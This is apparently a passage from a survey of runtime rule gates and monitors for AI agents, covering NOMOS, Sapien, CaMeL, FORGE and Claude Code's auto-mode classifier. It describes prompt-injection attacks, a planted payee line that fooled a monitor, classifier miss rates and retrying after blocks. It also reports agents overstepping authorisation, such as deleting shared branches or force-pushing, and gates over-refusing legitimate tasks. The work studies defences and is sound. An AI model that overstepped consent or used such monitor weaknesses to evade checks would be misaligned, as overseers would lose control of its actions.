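Many rules depend on something that happened in the conversation, such as the customer's approval. NOMOS takes such facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, not from anything the agent says. An injected note that the customer has approved a transfer therefore doesn't count as approval, even if it misleads the agent.

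An approval also covers only one attempt. In one session the customer approved a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent immediately tried again. The gate refused the second call because the agent might have changed the details after the customer said yes.

This caution can also prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Yu and colleagues wrote rules for an assistant in a workplace chat system that limited it largely to people, channels and links that the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but completed legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. To summarise an article that a colleague posted, for example, the assistant has to open a link that it found in the chat rather than in the user's request, and the gate can't distinguish that link from an attacker's.

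The rules for a banking assistant interfere much less with users' requests, because users usually name the payee or have paid them before. The rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked sessions the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to someone in the customer's payment history, which the rules allowed.

### Two agent models under the same rules

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a second set of rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, which they wrote by hand so that the gate would not be tested against its own rules. The first agent model was Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google. Without the gate, 66.3% of its changes to the airline's database broke a rule, compared with 2.6% with the gate. In retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The ungated figures drop to 36.8% and 13.6% if the confirmation rule is read as letting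 a single "yes" cover several changes that the agent has announced together.

Success on airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and success on retail tasks fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the airline gains in pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4 were.

The researchers then gave the same ten airline rules to a different agent model, Llama 3.3 70B. Violations fell from 86.9% of its changes to 7.1%, and task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. This supports the claim that a company can replace the model without compiling its rules again. But the gated Llama agent made only 28 changes in 250 sessions, down from 413. It succeeded in 117 sessions, at least 89 of them without changing anything. Many airline tasks evidently reward an agent for leaving the database unchanged, which favours any gate that blocks most changes. Retail is a better test of whether an agent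 can follow the rules and still do its job, and the number of changes there fell only slightly, from 611 to 582.

### When the coded rule differs from the written one

All three teams found places where the coded rules and the company's document disagreed.

Of the 40 violations that got past NOMOS in retail, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one on where a refund may go and one forbidding the exchange of an item for an identical one. Another 13 occurred because the confirmation rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. In the airline domain, all three remaining violations were wrong baggage charges.

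The hand-written rules used to measure these violations had also lacked the two retail clauses. Yu and colleagues discovered this when they asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge a sample of calls and compared its verdicts with the transcripts. Adding the two clauses roughly doubled the measured violation rate with the gate in place, from 3.3% to 6.9%.

Other rules existed but covered too much. The airline's document bars passengers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them change cabins on those flights. Both changes use the same tool, and the compiled rule blocked it for every basic economy booking. The audit found four legitimate cabin changes that the gate had refused. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so they matched the compiled rules on all 228 of the gate's airline refusals when Yu and colleagues compared the two sets on recorded sessions.

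A compiled rule can even reverse the instruction it came from. The phone company's document tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. An early version of the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check because its condition and tool both existed. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying sessions recorded without a gate, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful sessions. Such a replay can expose a rule that refuses too much, but not one that allows too much, because that rule produces no suspicious refusals to count.

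The baggage gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* went wrong in a similar way, since 40 of its 42 refusals blocked calls that the reference solution makes. Reddy and colleagues also traced most of the small loss in retail to a coding error that made a gate refuse corrected calls the tool itself would have accepted. They conclude that developers must audit each gate's precision, because a deterministic gate makes the same mistakes every time.

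Lean's proofs establish that the program follows the coded rules, but Sankar and colleagues state that errors or omissions in writing those rules remain undetected. To look for such mistakes, they had a language model compare agents' calls with the benchmark's original document. It flagged 182 calls that LEANGUARD had allowed. The model was also one of those under test, and some of its flags were wrong. In 37 cases it lacked facts that the gate had used, such as a record that the customer was abroad. But 69 calls involved matters that the Lean rules did not cover. Some of these, such as handing a customer to a human too early, violated the document, while others concerned things it does not regulate.

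In another 71 flagged calls, the question was whether the customer had actually consented. In these experiments, a separate language model read the conversation and produced the record of consent that the gate relied on. It sometimes made mistakes, such as leaving out a limit the customer had set on the payment. The proof guarantees that a matching record exists, but the customer may not have agreed to what it contains.

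Even a complete and correct translation covers only the company's rules. *Think Before You Act* found that 42 of the 101 incorrect calls it examined broke none of the conditions JevAct had derived from the written rules, because those conditions did not describe what the customer wanted. If a customer asks to cancel one of two refundable bookings and the agent cancels the other, the agent has not broken any of the airline's rules.

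## Rules over sequences of calls in the Sapien policy engine

A gate that checks one call at a time would let the shop's agent pay out 540 dollars on one order in three refunds of 180, each within the 200-dollar cap.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) describes a leak that arises in the same way. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The file contains an API key, which works like a password for an online service. Each step is ordinary, but together they send the key to GitHub. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

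They replayed the session with several protections. A sandbox with fixed rules let the key through because it could not detect that the file was sensitive. Their prototype could either cut off network access for the publishing step or hide the file from that step so that the rest of the project was still published. But the prototype relied on an "oracle" to supply a suitable rule before each call, and the experiment did not settle who or what would write those rules.

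### A rule for each request

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a rule for that one task before the agent starts work. For example, the rule permits a transfer if the user asked to refund last week's payment, but not if they asked for a summary of their inbox. Because the rule comes from the request, it can also catch mistakes that a company's general rules miss, such as cancelling the wrong one of two refundable bookings.

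The model that writes the rule receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so an email or web page that the agent reads later can't influence the rule, even if it takes over the agent. Sapien relies on the request being genuine and on the model translating it accurately into a rule.

A Sapien rule describes whole sequences of calls. The engine permits a call only if the calls made so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of some sequence that the rule describes. The notation comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text:

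- `read_order . issue_refund` means first one call, then the other;
- `read_order + read_inbox` means either call;
- `read_order*` means any number of calls, including none;
- `(read_order . issue_refund) || (read_inbox . send_email)` means both sequences, with their steps interleaved in any way that keeps each sequence in order.

Under the first rule, the engine blocks a refund until the agent has read the order. It then allows one refund and blocks a second because the sequence is complete.

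Rules can also require an argument to equal a fixed value or pass a predicate, a short Python function that returns true or false. Writing `@x` after a call saves its arguments and result under the name x for later predicates to use. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the rule makes the agent list the invoices before paying, fixes the vendor as Acme and accepts only an amount that appears in the list.

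### A cap on the total refund

Suppose a shop employee asks the agent to refund the broken items in order A-117, up to 200 dollars in total. The paper has no example of this kind, but a rule in its notation could look like this:

```
read_order(order="A-117") .
(issue_refund(order="A-117",
              amount=PREDICATE(within_total))@refunds)*

def within_total(amount):
    paid = sum(r.args["amount"] for r in refunds)
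    return amount > 0 and paid + amount <= 200
```

Inside a repeated part of a rule, a saved name holds a list with one record for each completed call. If the list `refunds` starts empty, the engine decides as follows:

| Proposed call | Refunded so far | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order(A-117)` | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| `issue_refund(A-117, 180)` | 0 | 180 | Allowed |
| `issue_refund(A-117, 180)` | 180 | 360 | Refused |
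| `issue_refund(A-117, 20)` | 180 | 200 | Allowed |

After the refusal, the agent receives a message with the argument that failed and the predicate's code, so it can work out that 20 dollars remain. The condition `amount > 0` stops a negative refund from making room under the cap.

This rule has some of the same weaknesses as AgentCore's session-aware rules. A new request about the same order starts a new list. Refunds checked at the same moment would also all pass, because the engine adds a call to the list only after the call returns.

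The example uses an employee's request because Sapien does not check the request itself. If the shop treated a customer's email as the request, the customer could ask for 500 dollars, so the shop would still need its own fixed cap.

### Deferred parts and questions of meaning

Some requests depend on details in a source that the agent hasn't read yet. Tiffany and colleagues give the example "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". The first rule permits only fetching that page, followed by a gap marked `defer`. Once the agent has the page, Sapien passes its contents to the rule-writing model, which writes a rule for the remaining steps. If the page lists forwarding an invoice to accounting and emailing Alice a summary of a file, the new rule allows one forwarded message and one email, with both recipients fixed.

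Anyone who can edit the page can now influence the rule. The researchers accept this because the user chose to base the decision on the page, and an attacker with that access could add a malicious task to the list anyway.

Python code also can't check whether the email to Alice is a faithful summary. For such conditions, a predicate can send a language model a yes/no question with only the texts it needs to compare. Text in the file might trick this model into answering yes. The attacker would then get past that one condition, but the policy would still require the agent to read the file first and send a single email to Alice.

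### How the engine follows the agent's progress

Sapien compiles each rule into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows. Each state is a point in the task, and each arrow is a call that moves the task forward. The refund rule needs one state before the agent reads the order and one after. A refund follows an arrow from the second state back to itself and changes only the saved list.

The engine therefore keeps track of pairs (q, ρ), where q is a state and ρ holds the saved values. It sometimes needs several pairs at once. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and reply to a question from Bob, and each task starts with a search of the inbox. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either task because the rule leaves the search terms open, so the engine keeps a pair for each possibility.

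A second search, for "Acme", again leaves two possibilities, with the saved results the other way round. The agent then forwards a message. Only one possibility has the Acme results saved under the name that the invoice predicate uses, so the engine discards the other. The engine refuses any call that none of the remaining possibilities permits.

### How many attacks the rules exclude

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes/no question would get the answer the attacker wanted, and that a deferred part written from attacker-controlled text would permit everything. Security tests usually plant an injection instead and count how often the agent obeys it, which partly measures the model's own resistance.

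The evaluation compared Sapien with a plain list of permitted tools that a language model wrote for each task. It used AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks across 32 applications and more than 600 tools.

| Share of attacks excluded | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
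| Toolathlon subset, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The tool list does well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools that each task requires, so a tool list has little to remove. Toolathlon is therefore the better test of rules about sequences and arguments, but its results depend on which attacks the researchers thought of.

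Most of the remaining attacks (82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon) depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a file the agent was supposed to write. Others exploited loose rules. For example, some rules specified the folder for a new file but not its name, which let an attacker change other files in the folder.

Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Without attacks, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without rules. On the Toolathlon subset, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without rules. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data that the rule-writing model had not seen. For example, one rule specified "London Luxury Hotel", but the database contained "London Luxury".

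Agents recovered from refusals more easily on longer tasks. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to an allowed call, because the refused call was often the only way to finish the task.

Tasks also take longer with Sapien. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, the average time rose from 548 seconds to 679, and writing the rule took 148 seconds on average. On AgentDojo's short tasks, average times rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds, depending on the model.

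These results also depend on narrow tools. The researchers disabled Toolathlon's tool for running arbitrary Python code for every agent, and required Sapien's rules to specify which shell commands were acceptable. A predicate can easily check the amount of a refund, but it can't determine what an arbitrary program will do. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a protected file. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can track the copy. With a general shell, the engine receives only a command string, so the rule is only approximate.

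### Tracking where a value came from

Suppose the shop's agent reads a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. Sapien could block the email with a rule that fixes the recipient. Another approach, called provenance tracking, records which data influenced each call and refuses the call if the recipient or the message comes from a source that isn't allowed. Stricter schemes that follow labelled data through every step are called information-flow control.

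CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates tool use from untrusted data within the agent itself. It follows what *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes as the dual-LLM pattern, in which the model that can use tools never sees untrusted data, and a second model without tools reads that data instead. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL keeps planning apart from data processing, and an interpreter tracks how values depend on each other and checks the rules at each tool call.

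If an employee asks the agent to send Alice a summary of the supplier's page, the plan names Alice as the recipient before any model has read the page, so the page can affect the summary but not who receives it. If the employee instead asks the agent to write to whatever address the page gives, the interpreter records that the address came from the page, and a rule can block the call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted data, such as the page's content, can still determine which branch of an existing plan the agent follows, although it can't add a new branch. For example, if the plan is to email Bob if the item is in stock and Alice if it is not, the page's content determines who gets the email.

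*Language-Based Agent Control* found that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, even with its data-flow checks switched off. Separating the two models was evidently enough to stop those attacks. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which tested a similar agent, found that some classes of tasks require softer defences, and it reported gaps in CaMeL's protection.

### The event graph in FORGE

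FORGE adds provenance tracking to an existing agent. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. One such rule is:

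```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE refuses an action if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules pass the labels "tainted", for untrusted input, and "secret", for sensitive data, along the arrows. If the agent reads the supplier's page, opens the customer list and then writes an email to an outsider, both labels reach the email and FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow the email if the agent had read only the page.

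In a small test of this kind, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials when only its instructions forbade it. With FORGE it never did, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

The labels spread quickly because FORGE treats a model's message as dependent on everything in the model's history. Once the agent has read an untrusted page, everything it writes in that conversation is labeled as tainted. A rule that blocks every consequential action with this label will block a lot of legitimate work.

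Palumbo and colleagues measured the downside on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. They compared a strict information-flow rule set with a more selective one, which checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its recipient or target came from an acceptable source. Every agent in the table also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, a simple defence included in AgentDojo.

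| Additional defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Filtered list of tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, selective provenance rules | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict rules reduced task completion by 50 percentage points and stopped hardly any more attacks than the selective rules. The filtered list of tools is also a strong alternative. Compared with it, the selective rules prevent 2 more attacks in every 100, but the agent completes 11 fewer tasks in every 100. That trade-off makes sense for a bank transfer but perhaps not for a restaurant search.

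*APPA* (2026) is designed to reduce this drawback by letting the agent inspect untrusted data in a confined side process, so that the main conversation stays untainted. It reports completion rates of 64.2–91% and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. These runs used different benchmarks from FORGE's, so the figures are not comparable.

Provenance tracking also has a limitation that Sapien does not share. Tiffany and colleagues point out that information-flow systems approve any action that untrusted data has not influenced. If the agent emails the wrong colleague through its own error, the labels will not show the mistake.

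### Forged provenance

A record of where a value came from can be false. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on recorded AgentDojo sessions, without running an agent. One of their rules for the banking tasks flags a transfer if the payee does not appear in the account data as a sender or recipient. It flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of harmless sessions, compared with 79.2% and 44.0% for a rule that flagged any payment. The sample had only 25 harmless sessions, but a larger pool of 700 showed the same improvement.

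The researchers then planted a line in the text the agent reads, formatted like an entry in the account data and naming the attacker as a payee. With this line added, the rule accepted 94% of the 403 attack transfers it had previously flagged, because the monitor relied on the text's format without checking its source.

They closed the gap by accepting a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule flagged the same attacks and the same harmless sessions as before. An attacker who controls the account service, or can fake a matching lookup, could still get through.

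### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some rules are beyond any gate of this type. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. Formally, a set G of acceptable executions is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

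σ ∉ G ⇒ there is a step i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ G for every continuation τ.

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. Every violation therefore occurs at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The cap on total refunds is a safety property because a run breaks it as soon as the total passes 200 dollars. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states. Reading a file leads from the first to the second, and the second has no arrow for sending.

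A requirement that something eventually happen is not a safety property. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies Schneider's result to agents and gives the example "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow or refuse it before anyone can know whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that would have complied. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, and so would a different rule that required the confirmation first.

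Such monitors can't enforce limits on information flow either, because whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a single execution can't show that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as no sending after reading. Schneider warns that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable executions. FORGE's strict rules do this when they block harmless actions because the agent has read an untrusted page.

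The theorem sets an upper limit but doesn't show whether a gate is useful. A gate that refused every call would satisfy every safety property, but it would also block every refund to the shop's customers.

### Four classes of rules

Kekatos and colleagues sort rules for agents into four classes by the information needed to check them. The examples here are for the shop.

| Class | What the check needs | Example |
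|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The proposed call | No single refund above 200 dollars |
| Relational history-dependent | Data from earlier in the session | Refund only to the card found on the order |
| Metric history-dependent | Earlier events and the time since then | Refund only within 24 hours of a manager's approval |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of free text | No email that misstates the customer's rights |

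Existing benchmarks make it hard to test the two history-dependent classes. The researchers wrote five general rules that flag a risky action unless an approval came first. These flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 29.3% of harmless sessions. But AgentDojo's users speak only once, at the start, so no session contains an approval, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. The recordings also lack timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to demonstrate rules about elapsed time. In τ-bench, by contrast, customers and agents hold a conversation, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded sessions contain the user's permission before a change.

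These checks cannot enforce rules about what content means. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as misinformation, privacy leaks or bad advice, which leave no distinctive pattern of calls. Sapien's yes/no questions can catch some of these cases, but they are only as reliable as the model that answers them. The monitored trace also omits the agent's reasoning, so two agents that make the same calls for different reasons get the same verdict.

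## A model that judges each action in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer, where it can edit files, run shell commands and use the network. In its auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks any that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The classifier can base its decisions on what a command would do and what the user wanted, which a rule in ordinary code usually can't, but it also makes mistakes that nobody can find by reading its rules.

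### Why prompts and fixed rules were not enough

At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it edit a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that approval fatigue set in within weeks, as users paid less attention to each prompt the more prompts they saw. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

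These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude Code can present before it starts work, but only 3% of permission prompts. Users probably read plans more closely, although rejecting a plan is also the usual way to ask for changes to it.

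Many users found ways to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files or launch other programs, so such a rule gives nearly full access. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

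Narrower rules are hard to write for a shell, because a rule can check only the text of the command. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a rule that asks for approval when a command begins with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. The rule misses `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder.

Whether a command is acceptable can also depend on facts outside its text. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) is routine if the agent created it an hour ago, but not if it holds a colleague's unfinished work. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code loads for a project. Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules according to an automated estimate, and human labelling suggested that the true share was lower.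 For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects.

A sandbox avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code blocks network access by default and reduced the number of prompts by 84%, but developers must configure it for each new capability a task needs. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise run the agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off all prompts.

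### Three tiers of checks

Claude Code tries the cheapest checks first, and an action reaches the classifier only if neither of the first two tiers settles it:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search. The user's own rules can allow other actions, forbid them or require a prompt.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control.
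3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

A user's rule that allowed all Python commands would leave the third tier with little to review. Auto mode therefore suspends such rules and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)`, which runs a project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument bypass the classifier. The `classifyAllShell` setting prevents most such cases by suspending every rule that allows shell commands, but each of these commands then has to wait for the classifier.

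The second tier also has exceptions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, changes to certain protected files go to the classifier even if the files are inside the project.

### A quick verdict, then a reasoned one

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents went too far. In one example adapted from the log, a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those whose names fit a pattern and writes a command to delete them.

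Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent is trying to help but takes a step the user did not authorise. The classifier's designers focused on this and on honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, because they had real examples of both. The classifier is also meant to stop actions caused by prompt injection or by a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic reported in March that it had not seen a model pursue its own goals in practice.

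The classifier reviews the deletion in two stages. It first produces a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, following an instruction to block when in doubt. If the token is "no", the command runs without further review. If it is "yes", the same model receives the same input, except that the final instruction now tells it to reason carefully before deciding. Here it should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

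Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning of the second stage is needed only occasionally. The second stage also takes less computation than a fresh request, because it can reuse most of the processing of the shared input. However, it reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can clear an action flagged by mistake but can't catch one that the first stage wrongly let through.

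The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action by its real effect rather than by how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. It treats joined commands as a single action.

### Hard denials and the user's consent

The classifier's rules are written in English. A company can add its own and list the repositories, domains and cloud storage that it trusts. Anthropic documents four levels of precedence:

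- Hard denials block an action even if the user asks for it. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service.
- Soft denials block destructive or risky actions, such as releasing software to customers or force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared repository.
- Exceptions lift soft denials for routine work, such as installing software packages that the project already lists.
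- An explicit request from the user lifts the remaining soft denials if it describes the exact action.

Under the last of these, a user authorises a force-push by writing "force-push this branch", but not by writing "clean up the repo". The consent normally covers one action, so another force-push needs a new request. Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

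Anthropic calls hard denials unconditional because no request or exception can override them, but they work only if the classifier, a language model, recognises that an action falls under the rule. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends `permissions.deny`, a list of patterns that ordinary code checks before the classifier runs. This check always produces the same result for the same command, but it matches only the command's text. A company that wants to prevent uploads to public sites therefore has reason to use both hard denials and `permissions.deny`, along with a sandbox that restricts the network.

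Custom rules can also weaken the gate by accident. A company that writes its own list of hard denials has to include `"$defaults"`, or its list replaces the built-in rule against exfiltration. One developer's exception can override a soft denial set by the organisation.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of the matching rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". After the blocked deletion, the agent could remove only the local branches or ask the user which remote ones to delete. The user can also open a list of blocked actions and tell the agent to retry one.

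After the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This stops an overeager or compromised agent from trying one variation after another, and draws attention to a classifier that keeps blocking legitimate work.

An unattended run has no user to ask, so under the March design Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A few wrong refusals no longer end a long job, but an agent doing something dangerous can also keep trying.

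If the classifier gives no usable answer, for example because the request fails, the action does not run. Auto mode fails closed here, unlike the airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*.

### What the classifier reads

In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's other text, including its explanations and its descriptions of the calls, and all tool results. Anthropic describes the classifier as "reasoning-blind by design".

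The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent trying to delete the remote branches might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that it had created the branches itself. The classifier has to look for approval in the user's own messages. NOMOS treats customers' approvals in a similar way.

Claude Code withholds tool results from the classifier because prompt injections usually appear in files and web pages. An injection might take over the agent, but the classifier never reads the injected text and usually doesn't need it to judge the agent's actions. For example, if the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown website, the user's messages contain no request for that, whatever led the agent to try it.

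A separate check, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them. When it finds something suspicious, it warns the agent to follow what the user asked for, but it doesn't block anything. A successful injection would have to influence the agent despite any warning and produce an action that the classifier accepts.

Anthropic tested two alternative sets of inputs for the classifier. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on real overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and limits the influence of the agent's own framing. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for either comparison.

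The restricted input also leaves out facts that would help the classifier. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found this ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. It also can't learn that a repository is public from a command the agent ran, because it sees the command but not the output. Anthropic accepts this loss of provenance in return for resistance to prompt injection. FORGE made the opposite choice, which severely hindered legitimate work.

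Claude Code has since begun to look up some of the missing facts itself, as the airline's cancellation gate did, instead of relying on the agent's account. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. When a fact is still missing, a rule can require caution. For example, if the agent asks to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the conversation does not show the variable's value, the classifier blocks the command until someone writes out the path.

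The classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, so a project's instruction never to force-push guides both it and the agent. The file is usually part of the repository, which means the classifier no longer relies only on the user's messages as evidence of what people want.

In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's own model requests. The documentation describes removing tool results only for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, so this may not fully apply to reviews on the server.

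An agent can delegate work to another agent, called a subagent. This is a problem for a classifier that relies on the user's messages, because the first agent's instructions look like a user's request from the subagent's side, so anything they contain would appear authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It reviews the subagent's actions as they happen, and then the finished work, in case something the subagent read has misled it. If this last review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

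The classifier can block a dangerous action even if the agent's stated reasons sound innocent. Anthropic regards chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads the agent's reasoning, as a complement for catching harmless-looking actions taken for bad reasons.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second was 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data to an outside destination.

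| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Exfiltration missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would block about 850 of every 10,000 harmless calls, and the second stage releases all but about 40 of them. It also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage caught, which raises the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

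Even 0.4% adds up over a long session. If an agent makes 500 harmless calls of this kind and each has the same independent chance of a wrong refusal, the expected number of wrong refusals is 500 × 0.004 = 2. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

This would be a serious problem if each refusal ended the session, but the agent usually tries another way. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A team whose everyday work uses a server that the classifier does not trust may see the same wrong refusal repeatedly, while another team sees none. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. Since the 10,000 calls all came from Anthropic's staff, other companies may see a different rate.

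The 17% miss rate is about 9 of the 52 cases, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases include only dangerous actions that someone noticed, which may be easier to recognise than those that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage and to compare inputs, so the miss rate on new cases could be higher. Both the default model and the rules have changed since March, which could have moved the rate in either direction.

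In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission to force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct this but found no version that did more good than harm.

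These errors are hard to remove because people rarely spell out everything they authorise. A user who says "fix the deployment" has agreed to some changes on the server but hasn't said which. A stricter classifier would trigger more of the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace. The model that recorded customers' consent for LEANGUARD also made mistakes.

A miss rate this high makes the limit of three consecutive blocks more important. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three times would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because the same classifier reading almost the same conversation will tend to give the same answer. But unattended runs no longer stop after three consecutive blocks, so an agent in one can make more attempts.

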